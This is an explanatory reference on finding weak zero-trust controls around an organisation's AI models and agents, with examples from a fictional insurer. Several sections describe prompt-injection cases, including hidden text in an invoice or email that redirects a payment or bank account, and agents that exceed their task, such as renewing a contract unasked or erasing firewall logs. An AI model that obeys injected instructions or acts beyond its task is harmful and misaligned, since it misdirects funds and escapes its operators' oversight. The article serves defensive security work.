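# How to find the weakest zero-trust controls around an organisation's AI systems before an incident

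## Zero trust, and what AI systems add to it

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which an organisation decides on each access request afresh and allows only the least access that the task needs. No user, device or program gets access merely because of where it sits on the network or because someone approved it before. The older perimeter approach relied on a firewall between the office network and the internet, and whoever got inside could reach most of what was there. An attacker who stole one password or infected one laptop could then move from machine to machine with little to stop them.

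Organisations now also run AI models and agents. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. Many organisations want to apply zero trust to these systems too. To find the weak points before an attacker does, they need a fairly exact idea of what zero trust requires and what changes when a program takes instructions from the text it reads.

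The ideas behind zero trust are older than the name. The security author Rick Howard starts the short history in his essay *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* (2026) in 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the design principle of "least privilege", which gives each user and program only the permissions its job requires. In the early 2000s a group called the Jericho Forum argued that companies could no longer depend on a perimeter. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" and published the model in 2010. Google redesigned its own network along similar lines after a Chinese government attack. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned these ideas into a vendor-neutral reference document, and the recent guidance on AI builds on it.

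### NIST's definition and its seven tenets

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) defines zero trust as a collection of concepts for minimising uncertainty, which nobody can remove entirely, in enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" in the face of "a network viewed as compromised". Each decision involves authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed.

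Seven tenets spell the definition out. In plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same security wherever it starts. A place on the office network earns a device nothing.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the task. Approval for one resource does not carry over to another.
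4. The decision follows a policy that takes in current facts: the identity, the state of the device and its software, the time, the location, and any departure from usual behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its equipment and software, and trusts none of it inherently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access and then continue, so that a new resource or odd behaviour can trigger a fresh check.
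7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

The third tenet is looser than the definition because it applies to each session rather than each request. Rose and colleagues also allow that the evaluation may have happened only "sometime recently". The difference is small for a person opening a few files, but an agent can make a long series of calls within one session, so an early approval may end up covering actions that nobody had in mind when the session began.

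Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence. They also exclude public services with anonymous users, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on those users. The tenets therefore do not cover visitors to a public chatbot, but they do cover the chatbot's connections to company databases.

Practice lags well behind the guidance. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on a practice guide with 19 example implementations, so organisations have models to copy. Yet the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) that only five of 22 civilian agencies had fully addressed the selected federal guidance in their zero-trust plans. GAO examined plans, which are easier to produce than the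 controls they describe.

### Decision points, enforcement points and the implicit trust zone

In NIST's model, two components stand between the requester and the resource. The policy decision point decides whether to allow the request. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and allows or blocks the request accordingly.

The decision point consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine uses the organisation's rules and outside information, such as reports on a device's state, to decide whether to allow access, and logs the decision. If access is approved, the administrator creates any credential the session needs and signals the enforcement point to open the connection. If the engine later withdraws approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to close it.

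Rose and colleagues call the area behind the enforcement point the implicit trust zone, and they illustrate it with an airport. The security checkpoint is the decision and enforcement point. The boarding area beyond it is the implicit trust zone, where passengers, staff and crew are all trusted because they came through the checkpoint. The checkpoint can't control what happens afterwards, so if two passengers exchange bags beside the gate, the earlier screening of each becomes less reliable.

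NIST therefore advises moving enforcement points as close to the resource as possible and making each zone as small as possible. Some zone always remains, so when checking a real system, it is useful to know how large each zone is and what is inside it.

### One request along the inference path

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The inference path is every step from the caller to the final log entry. For example, a clerk in an accounts department might ask an AI assistant to process a supplier's invoice.

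The clerk is the caller, and the assistant's software sends the request to a gateway, a program that receives traffic meant for the model. The gateway is a natural enforcement point, where the organisation can check who is calling and whether that person may use this model. The caller may also be a scheduled job or another agent, which uses a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or certificate that belongs to a program. Access policies have less information about these callers. According to Microsoft's documentation, agents obtain access tokens without the device, location or multi-factor login signals that its classic access policies use for people.

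The gateway passes the request to the model server, the software and hardware that run the model. This server often belongs to an outside provider, in which case the clerk's text leaves the organisation. If the provider runs the whole agent platform, it has much of the responsibility for the service's security, including keeping each customer's data separate from other customers' data, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). The customer still has to decide who may use the agent, which data it may access, and when a person must approve an action.

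An invoice means little on its own, so the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness, fetches the purchase order, the vendor record and some recent emails, and adds their text to the model's input alongside the clerk's request. If this lookup runs with the clerk's own permissions, it returns only documents the clerk could already open, but if it runs under a service account that can read every file, the assistant may show the clerk information they have no right to see. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together in May 2026, gives the similar example of a calendar bot that can access everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's.

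The model then outputs text. Some of it may be an answer for the clerk, and some may be a tool call, which is a request for another system to do something, in this case schedule a payment. The harness sends the call to the payment system with a credential attached. The payment system may check only that the credential is valid, or it may also check that the payment belongs to the task the clerk set.

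Finally, OpenAI asks for a log that connects the person who started the work with the agent, the task, the action, any approval and the actual effect. If the log contains only the name of a shared service account, an investigator cannot tell from it whose request led to a payment.

If an organisation checks callers only at the gateway, anyone who gets through can reach everything from the model server to the payment system without being checked again.

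### Text that works as an instruction

Suppose the supplier's invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to send the money to a different account. The clerk won't see it, but the model will receive it with the rest of the invoice.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the usual defences work poorly against it. He gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden command to approve the application.

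The title compares prompt injection with an old attack on websites, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Developers learned to prevent that attack by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command and which part is data, so the database keeps the two apart whatever anyone types. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, or mark outside content as data, and both make an attack harder. David C argues from how the models work, not from measurements, that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. This gives a designer good reason to plan for some attacks getting through.

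David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. The six agencies give an invented example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action under its own name.

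In that scenario, and in the case of the doctored invoice, authentication works. The agent's identity is genuine, and its credential permits payments. With ordinary software, an organisation could infer much more from this about what the program will do, because the developers fixed in advance how it uses its access. An agent's next action depends partly on what it has just read, which a stranger may have written.

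David C passes on one remedy from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to reduce a model's privileges to those of a party while it processes that party's text. While reading the invoice, the assistant could then do nothing that the supplier could not do alone. The supplier cannot pay itself, so the payment would have to wait for a separate check. The rule is sound, but it gives up the reason for having the assistant, which was to read invoices and pay them in one go.

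### Who has extended zero trust to AI

Several organisations published versions of zero trust for AI in 2026. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), an open specification for using existing tools to govern agents, came out in February. The guidance from Microsoft, Anthropic and the six agencies followed in the spring.

Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, from March, applies three zero-trust principles to AI. "Verify explicitly" now means continuously evaluating the identity and behaviour of agents as well as people. "Least privilege" extends to models, prompts, plugins and data sources. "Assume breach" means designing for prompt injection and corrupted data. The concern is that agents with too much access, or under someone else's influence, become "double agents" that work against their owners. A follow-up in June, Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* (2026),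 added AI checks to the company's automated assessment tool. It also advised treating an agent's memory, the information it keeps for later use, as a separate security boundary and recording where each item came from. The tool assesses the settings and activity of a customer's Microsoft environment, so a good result is probably weak evidence about a model server elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) says more bluntly that older controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". It calls for cryptographic identities, permissions that cover a single task, protection of memory against tampering, and defences as fast as automated attackers. It also discusses "least agency", an idea that the security non-profit OWASP promotes. Least agency limits how much a program may decide for itself, whereas least privilege limits what it can reach. The newsletter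 Resilient Cyber gives the example of an agent that may, for good reasons, read a customer database and send emails. A prompt injection can combine the two into a leak without breaking any access rule. A tool that ran only fixed queries would provide much less opportunity for such a leak.

Resilient Cyber also highlights the guide's distinction between hard boundaries, which the infrastructure enforces whatever the model does, and soft boundaries, which work only if the model follows them. A system prompt that tells an agent to ask before deleting files is a soft boundary that people often mistake for a hard one.

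Howard's essay mostly criticises this guide. The guide names no authors and cites no sources, so Howard considers it a commercial. It traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis, then skips to 2020. It also gives all US federal agencies a 2027 deadline, but that date belongs to the Defense Department, and civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024. Howard nevertheless finds the security content competent. These criticisms don't discredit the recommended controls, but readers cannot trace a recommendation back to evidence, and the visible mistakes are a reason for caution about claims that are harder to check. Where the guide and NIST make the same recommendation, NIST is the better authority to cite.

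The six agencies take the most conservative position. They write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should secure them within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of setting up a separate discipline. They recommend aligning controls for agents with NIST's zero-trust document. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and a central policy decision point should verify identity and authorisation for each request, which is stricter than NIST's session rule. For now, they would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Such caution carries its own risk. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, points out in *Zero risk isn't the job* that when security teams refuse to allow agents, employees connect them anyway, and nobody can see them.

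### Whether checking identity is enough

The agencies concede that rules made for people do not always carry over to agents, and that tools and standards are immature. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which deals with shared supercomputers, goes further and calls zero trust that focuses on who is asking "necessary but insufficient". Authentication stops an agent without credentials, and authorisation stops one that reaches beyond its permissions. But a hijacked agent with a legitimate user's credentials passes both checks, and it can send data out through its encrypted connection to the model provider, which the site has to leave open.

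Their system turns the task into a list of permitted files, destinations, tools and data volumes, monitors what the agent does on each machine, and restricts or stops the job when the agent strays from the list. It detected all four kinds of attack they built to test it. The written limits alone caught 75%, and catching the rest required signatures of known attacks. The researchers created both the attacks and the rules, so the 75% may well overstate how effective the method is.

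All of this is consistent with NIST, whose fourth and sixth tenets already call for attention to behaviour and for repeated checks. Li and colleagues present their system as an extension of zero trust. Howard also thinks the strategy didn't need rewriting, and treats least agency as least privilege for a program that can act by itself. But a common way of deploying zero trust falls short, because the organisation checks identity when it first grants access and then assumes everything else is in order.

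The harder problem is stating what the agent's task includes. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. No attacker is involved. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, a check on credential, vendor and amount would let the renewal through, even though it commits the company to a contract and nobody gave the agent that job. The decision point can stop the renewal only if someone has written a task description for it that excludes new commitments.

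## What counts as a gap

A gap is a connection on the inference path where access relies on trust that isn't backed by a decision that is current, enforced and recorded. A connection is one caller reaching one resource, such as an assistant updating a customer's record. To find its weak points, an organisation has to look at individual connections rather than list which systems require a login, because an agent can hold a valid credential and still do something nobody asked it to do.

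An auditor can test a connection against that definition with five questions:

1. Who is calling, and on whose behalf?
2. What decided that this caller may do this?
3. Where does a component enforce the decision, and can the caller reach the resource by another route?
4. How recent is the decision?
5. What record proves it?

If even one of them has no good answer, the connection is a gap.

### Where the questions come from

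Each question is based on NIST's seven tenets, but combining the questions into a test is this reference's own idea. Under the tenet that every data source and computing service is a resource, the model server and the log store are in scope just as much as the customer database.

**Who is calling.** The fourth tenet bases access on identity, and Rose and colleagues describe an approved subject as a combination of user, application and device. A good identity check for an agent therefore covers the program, the machine it runs on and the person it is working for. A shared service account does not reliably identify any of these.

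The third and fourth tenets call for least privilege and a policy that uses current facts. A good answer to "What decided this access request?" names a rule and the facts that went into it. "It's on the internal network" is not a good answer, because the second tenet rules out trust based on location alone.

The sixth tenet requires strict enforcement before access. An enforcement point can apply policy only to traffic that passes through it, so a check at the gateway does not stop a caller who reaches the server another way. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends enforcing policy at the receiving end, where each service accepts connections only from callers that its policy names. It treats network segmentation, which divides a network into separate zones, as a backstop.

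NIST's phrase "sometime recently" sets no time limit, so the organisation has to choose a maximum age for access decisions itself. The sixth tenet suggests that a decision should lapse early if the caller asks for a new resource, the resource changes, or the caller behaves oddly.

**What record proves it.** The seventh tenet is to collect as much information as possible about access requests, and the policy engine in NIST's architecture logs each decision. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint on reference architecture, lists the evidence that controls against each threat should leave. For prompt injection, the list includes input validation logs, injection alerts and logs of the tool calls the system authorised.

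A missing record counts as a gap because an auditor who arrives six months later cannot tell whether a check happened or everyone just assumed it did. This standard is strict, since an unrecorded decision may have been sound.

Most organisations will find many gaps by this standard, since NIST calls its tenets an ideal. The definition identifies gaps but does not rank them.

### A fictional insurer

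Suppose an insurer has a claims assistant that reads customers' emails and updates their claims, using a model hosted on the insurer's own model server. The insurer's developers use coding agents that run on an outside vendor's model. Developers and their agents install software libraries from an internal package mirror, which stores local copies. The mirror also serves a test environment, where the insurer tries out new agents with fewer restrictions than usual.

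The table applies the five questions to two connections.

| Question | Claims assistant to claims database | Test environment to package mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | The assistant, with its own certificate. The database cannot tell whose email started the task. | Any machine on the internal network. The mirror asks for no credential. |
| What decided? | A role that allows changes to any claim. | A firewall rule that admits every internal address. |
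| Where does it take effect? | At a gateway, but the database also accepts the assistant's account directly. | At the edge of the internal network. The mirror itself checks nothing. |
| How recent is it? | The gateway checks the certificate on every call. Nobody has reviewed the role for fourteen months. | Three years old. The test environment is newer than the rule. |
| What record is there? | The account, the claim and the time, with no link to the email. | Network addresses and file names, which the mirror deletes after a week. |

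The claims connection would probably pass a quick review, because the assistant has its own identity and the gateway checks it every time. But the role is too broad, there is a direct route to the database, and the log doesn't show which message prompted a change to a claim.

The mirror is worse, although it looks more ordinary. It allows uploads as well as downloads because developers publish the insurer's own libraries there. An agent in the test environment could upload an altered library, and a coding agent could later install it on a developer's machine. The insurer's network diagram shows the test environment as isolated, which is true only of direct connections to live systems.

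### Six kinds of gap

Gaps differ in what has gone wrong, and so in how someone might find them.

- **The control is absent.** The package mirror requires no credential from anyone.
- **The control is misplaced.** The gateway checks calls to the claims database, but a caller with the assistant's account can go around it.
- **The control is misconfigured.** The gateway applies a role that covers every claim, when each task concerns one.
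- **The control is out of date.** The mirror's firewall rule was reasonable when only developers' machines had internal addresses.
- **Nobody has tested the control.** The model server's settings tell it to refuse calls from anything except the claims assistant. Nobody has ever sent it a call from somewhere else to see what happens.
- **The control works but cannot judge what the agent intends.** The identity is right, the rule is narrow and current, and the agent is following an instruction that a stranger hid in an email.

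One connection can have several of these problems at once, as the claims connection does. A map of what can reach what will show absent and misplaced controls. A review of settings will find many misconfigured controls and may find some that are out of date.

An untested control counts as a gap even though the model server may be entirely safe. The insurer has no evidence that the server rejects the calls it should reject, and can get that evidence only by attempting those calls.

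### Vulnerabilities, compliance failures and accepted risks

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program, such as a bug in the model server that lets a malformed request run code, and the supplier fixes it with a patch. The package mirror may have no bugs, and the gap comes from who can connect to it. Organisations can learn of vulnerabilities from public lists. Anthropic's April advice starts with two: a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and a scoring system that estimates daily how likely each known flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. But no public list shows that the insurer's test environment shares a mirror with its developers.

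A vulnerability may give an attacker a foothold on one machine, and the gaps in the controls around that machine then determine how much else the attacker can reach.

A compliance failure means the organisation has not done what a law, contract or standard requires. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025) examined whether the US Department of Defense had developed the strategy, principles, architecture and implementation plans that Congress required. A department could have all of these documents and still run an unsecured package mirror, or miss a filing deadline while its systems were in good order.

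An accepted risk is still a gap, but one that somebody with the authority to accept it has decided to tolerate. The acceptance should have a named owner, a reason and an end date, or it is hard to distinguish from neglect. Accepting a risk can be the safer course. If the insurer banned coding agents until every connection passed all five questions, some developers would use them anyway, without the logs that an approved agent leaves even when it has a known flaw. Clinton warns about this kind of unseen adoption.

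### When a document misleads the agent

Suppose the insurer repairs the claims connection. The assistant now receives a credential for one claim at a time, the direct route to the database is gone, and the log links each change to an email. Then an email arrives with a hidden instruction to change the bank account for the payout. The change still goes through, because the email concerns the claim the credential covers and the assistant is allowed to edit bank details.

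This still counts as a gap of the sixth kind, because access rested on unsupported trust. The change was allowed on the assumption that the assistant was carrying out the customer's wishes, and nothing checked that. There is a case for calling it a failure of the model rather than of access control, since every component did its job. Resilient Cyber describes the access controls in its own example, in which an agent leaks customer data, as "technically correct".

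An agent connection is a gap only if it lets whoever wrote the text the agent is reading do more than they could do themselves. This limit follows from the remedy that David C passed on, which is to cut a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Without the limit, almost every agent connection would count as a gap, because almost every agent reads text from outsiders. If customers can already change their own phone numbers on an insurer's website, an email that tricks the assistant into changing the sender's phone number gains the sender nothing. That isn't a gap, provided that the insurer has verified the sender, which takes more than checking the address in the "from" line. If the website requires a second check before changing bank details and the assistant doesn't, that is a gap.

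### When nobody can inspect the model

The coding agents send the insurer's source code to a vendor, and the vendor's model sends back proposed changes. The insurer cannot examine the model or confirm which version answered. The five questions apply to connections, so this alone does not establish a gap, and the answers differ between the code going out and the changes coming back.

The insurer can treat every change the agent proposes as untrusted. It can run the agent's commands in an isolated workspace and require tests and a human review before any code goes live. The insurer then decides which changes to admit, so the secrecy of the model matters much less.

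Outgoing code is harder to control. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that many cloud services don't let customers install their own security components, and suggest applying policy to the requester's identity instead. The insurer can therefore decide which code the agents may send, and record what they send. After that, it relies on a contract to limit how long the vendor keeps the code and who sees it. If the only proof of compliance is the vendor's own assurance, the connection fails the question about records. Most customers will probably accept that risk, and they should document that decision.

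Hosting a model in-house helps less than one might expect. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* points out that nobody can verify a model's integrity just by examining its code, because its behaviour comes from training data. The insurer can use a digital signature to confirm that its model server loaded the approved file, but not to predict how the model will respond to an email unlike any it has processed.

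### When a control only slows the attacker

Some controls slow an attack without preventing it. A rate limit caps requests per minute, for example, and an unusual network port makes a service slightly harder to find. Anthropic's guide to zero trust for agents judges such controls by whether they make an attack impossible or just tedious. It argues that automated attackers have "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost", so tedium does not deter them. The guide classes rate limits, extra network hops, unusual ports and login codes sent by text message as controls that only add tedium. It contrasts these with credentials tied to a piece of hardware, tokens that expire, cryptographic identities and network paths that do not exist. When in doubt, it recommends removing a capability instead of throttling it.

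Howard, in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, calls this test the most useful thing in the guide but doubts its premise, because attackers who use AI also pay for their tokens and so none has an unlimited budget. The objection is right in principle, but its force depends on what the attacker stands to gain. An attack that takes 10,000 attempts at five cents each costs $500, which would deter someone who hopes to steal $200 but not someone who hopes to steal a database. Howard concedes that the premise is "probably true enough" for now.

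A better reason to keep some friction is that it gives defenders time. The amount an attacker can take is roughly the rate of theft multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop it. Suppose a thief with the claims assistant's credential can read 60 claims a minute, and the insurer needs eight hours to notice and cut off access. The thief gets 28,800 claims. A limit of 60 an hour reduces that to 480. If nobody is watching, the limit only delays the loss, and the thief has 100,000 claims after about ten weeks.

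According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), Anthropic's guide recommends starting with two measurements. Dwell time is how long an anomaly continues before a person notices it. Coverage is the share of alerts that someone investigates. An organisation that knows neither number cannot judge how well its rate limits protect it.

A control that only slows an attacker, such as a rate limit, doesn't help when a single action does the damage. Changing one bank account is enough to divert a payout, however few changes the limit allows per hour. A sensible rule is to count such a control as enforcement only where someone would detect and stop the attack before the loss became serious.

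The two sides of the test also overlap. A token that expires after ten minutes limits how long a thief can use it, but a program that steals it can do a great deal in that time. Resilient Cyber, summarising the same guide, puts rate limits among the hard boundaries. Both classifications are reasonable. One is based on whether an agent can talk its way past a control, and the other on whether the control stops the attack. A rate limit does well on the first criterion and badly on the second.

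### What maturity scores measure

Organisations more often describe their zero-trust progress with a maturity score than with a list of gaps. The best-known scheme is the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It divides security into five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data), with three capabilities that run across them all (visibility, automation and governance). An agency places itself at one of four stages in each pillar. At the Traditional stage, for example, it sets least privilege only when it creates an account, while at the Optimal stage it adjusts access automatically to what the task needs and monitors continuously. CISA says the model is meant to help agencies assess, plan and maintain their investments.

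The US Department of Defense counts activities instead. Its strategy has 152, and NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts the 91 that make up the "target level" into three phases of 14, 36 and 41. The news site DefenseScoop reported in December 2025 that the target level is due by the end of fiscal year 2027 and that the other 61 activities are for an advanced level. Each activity has defined outcomes. The first on the DoD list, "Inventory User", includes identifying which managed users have special privileges. The department also uses red teams, people who attack a system with permission, to test systems against the activities.

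Microsoft's Zero Trust Workshop is a planning exercise that covers 700 controls in 116 groups and now has a pillar for AI. It produces a roadmap for the following 12 to 24 months. Microsoft's Zero Trust Assessment automatically checks a customer's settings and produces ranked recommendations. In 2026 Microsoft extended the assessment to AI, security operations and infrastructure.

Anthropic's guide sorts controls for agents into tiers, which Anthropic's own page lists as Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and Resilient Cyber also refers to an Enterprise tier. "Advanced" is the middle tier in one version and the top tier in the other, so a customer whose supplier claims to have reached it should ask which version the supplier means. Pomerium also quotes Anthropic's expectation in the guide that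 each tier will become the one below it, so an organisation could drop a tier without changing anything.

There is a good case for scores. Microsoft says that checking settings by hand is slow and error-prone. A program can check them against a list every week, and a long list also reminds people of controls they hadn't thought about. Scores also let the leaders of a very large organisation see roughly where it stands, which would be hard to work out from separate lists of gaps. In February 2025 the defence department's zero-trust office could report that its 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*.

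The case against these schemes is that none of them scores connections, which attackers use. The insurer might have strong logins, well-managed laptops and central logs, and an assessor could fairly place it at CISA's Advanced stage for identity and devices, while the package mirror still accepted uploads from the test environment. The path from a customer's email through the assistant to the claims database also crosses several pillars, and a team can do well in each pillar without anyone having looked at the whole path. Counting activities is also a weak measure because a finished inventory of users, though useful, does not restrict what they can do.

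Automated assessments examine individual settings more closely, but only on systems they can read. Microsoft's tool would probably catch an over-privileged account in the insurer's Microsoft environment but miss a mirror and a model server that run outside it. Even on systems the tool can read, a setting that looks correct is weak evidence that the control works under attack, and no setting shows whether an agent understood its task.

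A low score is a fairly reliable sign of trouble, because it usually means that basic controls are absent, but the insurer can learn much less about any particular connection from a high score. The insurer should run the automated assessment first, since it takes little effort and catches ordinary mistakes, and then have its staff work through the five questions for the connections that the tool cannot read.

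## Mapping what exists and what can reach what

An auditor can ask the five questions only about known connections, so the work starts with a topology inventory, a map of the organisation's AI components, identities and data that shows which can reach which. An ordinary asset list is not enough, because it would include the insurer's test environment and package mirror without showing that the first can upload files to the second.

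### What goes on the map

The map needs an entry for every model, model server, agent, tool, data store, identity, vendor and log. Identities and logs are the easiest to leave off. Each account needs an entry separate from the programs that use it, because several programs may share the account, and anyone who steals it gains all its access. A log store needs an entry because it holds copies of prompts and customer records, and because an agent that can write to its own log can erase evidence of its actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

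For each connection, the map records the credential the caller uses, what that credential permits, which component enforces that limit, who owns the connection, and when somebody last checked it. For the claims assistant's connection to the claims database, the answers to the five questions fill in every field except the owner, where the insurer can name a department but no person.

The permission field should record the expected effect of each capability, as OpenAI recommends, because a service that lets an agent search support tickets may also let it change records or send messages. A connector that can only read today may gain a write action in its next update, so an entry can become wrong even if nobody at the insurer changes anything. For an agent that a vendor hosts, the map should also show where the harness runs, since a harness in the vendor's cloud may have access to the company's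 systems through a connector. If nobody can fill in a field, the auditor should leave it blank and treat the blank as a finding.

### Where to look

Each place an auditor can search has its own blind spots, so the insurer needs several.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Machines that connect to known AI services | Which program made the connection, laptops away from the office, models that run locally |
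| Cloud and billing records | Paid model servers, vendor accounts | Free tools, personal subscriptions, AI features inside software the company already buys |
| Identity systems | Accounts, keys, applications that use the company login | Agents that borrow a person's login, applications that keep their own user lists |
| Code repositories | Calls to models, tool definitions, keys left in code | Scripts that nobody saved there, and whether the code is running |
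| Employee devices | Installed tools, settings files, local models | Agents in a vendor's cloud, programs that run only briefly, personal devices |
| Outside scans | Services that anyone on the internet can contact | Everything behind the firewall |
| Interviews | Purposes, owners, unofficial workarounds | What people forget or would rather not admit |

NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (January 2026) divides this kind of search into 14 activities. Six cover users, devices, applications and code, data, network access rules, and policies. The other eight examine the tools an organisation will need later, such as those for logging, automation and antivirus protection.

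The cross-checking is the most useful part. To list its users, an organisation exports the accounts from every system that handles logins, converts them to one format, and checks them against system logs to find missing accounts. It searches separately for applications that manage their own users. For devices, it starts with existing documents and a manual audit, adds monitoring software, and then checks network logs for machines that are still missing. NSA suggests considering the application inventory before the user inventory, because it shows which applications keep their own user lists. None of the 14 titles mentions models or agents, so the insurer would have to add those.

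NSA also uses the finished inventory as a control, so the network refuses any device that isn't on the list. The six agencies similarly recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, periodically reconciling it with the live agents, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it. The comparison needs to run both ways, because a live agent that isn't registered may be an employee's experiment or an intruder, while a registered agent that is no longer live may have left behind a credential that still works.

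Such a registry can miss two kinds of agent. The agencies note that some agents create sub-agents in ways their operators cannot always see, and a monthly comparison would miss a sub-agent that existed for ten minutes. The registry should record which agents may create others. An unregistered agent that runs under an employee's own login is harder to stop, because it doesn't use a key of its own that anyone could refuse.

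### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program. An AI bill of materials also covers things like the model. OpenAI points to OWASP's version, AIBOM, as a way to document the software behind an agent and provide evidence of where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. The six agencies refer buyers of agents to CISA's minimum elements for software bills of materials.

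These lists help most when a component turns out to be bad. If someone discovers malicious code in a library, the insurer can look up which agents contain it instead of asking every team. But a bill of materials doesn't show what an agent can reach. The one for the claims assistant would be the same whether the assistant could change one claim or all of them. The agencies also warn that a bill of materials can go out of date quickly, since some agents and tools load new packages while they run.

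### AI that nobody approved

Bills of materials and registries cover only AI that somebody has declared. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. In the same survey, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The last figure is a good reason not to rely on interviews. The paper also cites IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered breaches, where one in five reported a breach involving unapproved AI and only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use. Because IBM studied breached organisations, the one-in-five figure does not apply to companies in general.

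Those figures cover all kinds of AI, so you can learn little about agents from them. For agents, Canale and Soulis rely on a security vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments. Of the developers, 50.8% had at least one MCP server, a program that provides tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. The same vendor estimates that security teams can see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. A security vendor has an interest in a low estimate, so I would not plan an audit around this one.

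Agents are also harder to detect than chatbots, which employees use in a browser, where the company's network equipment can record the visit. An agent may be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer, so a software inventory won't list it. It may also reach its model through a delivery network that carries unrelated services. Behavioural rules can mistake other software for agents. For example, a rule that flags any program that both talks to a remote service and runs commands will also flag ordinary software installers. Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on "behavioural twins", copies of the same program connected to a service that isn't AI, and both rules flagged every twin.

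Their own Windows detector combines the identity of the remote service with settings files and a history of what has run. On a test bench of 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, it flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the five runs. The bench was one workstation with programs they had built, so the test is better evidence about which clues work than about how many agents the detector would find in a company.

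When an agent ran only now and then, the detector caught it in about one scan in three. If scans are independent, eight hourly scans would all miss such an agent only about 4% of the time. More scanning does not help with an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud, because such an agent leaves nothing on the laptop.

### Estimating what the search missed

The insurer can use capture-recapture, a method for counting animals, to estimate how much its own searches missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks.

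Suppose the insurer finds 120 AI components through billing and identity records, and 90 through devices and code repositories, with 60 on both lists. The first search therefore found 60 of the 90 components in the second list, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of everything, then its 120 components are two thirds of the total:

120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The insurer has identified 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 components, so about 30 are missing. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, gives an estimated total of 179.5. The usual 95% interval runs from about 161 to 198, so 11 to 48 components are probably missing, which is precise enough to decide whether to keep searching.

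Software engineers have used the same arithmetic for decades. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as one catch and estimated how many defects remained.

The formula works only under conditions that *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out for records of deaths. The set of components must not change between searches, so the insurer should run both in the same week. Components that appear on both lists must be matched correctly. If ten of them are missed because their names differ, the overlap falls from 60 to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. Every component must also have the same chance of being found, which is rarely true, since a busy model server is much easier to find than one developer's script.

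The remaining condition is that the lists are independent, so appearing on one must not make a component more likely to appear on the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes how this fails in medicine. The hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the same people who notify the other registers, so a case that reaches one source tends to reach the others. This inflates the overlap, which makes the searches look more thorough than they were and the estimate too low.

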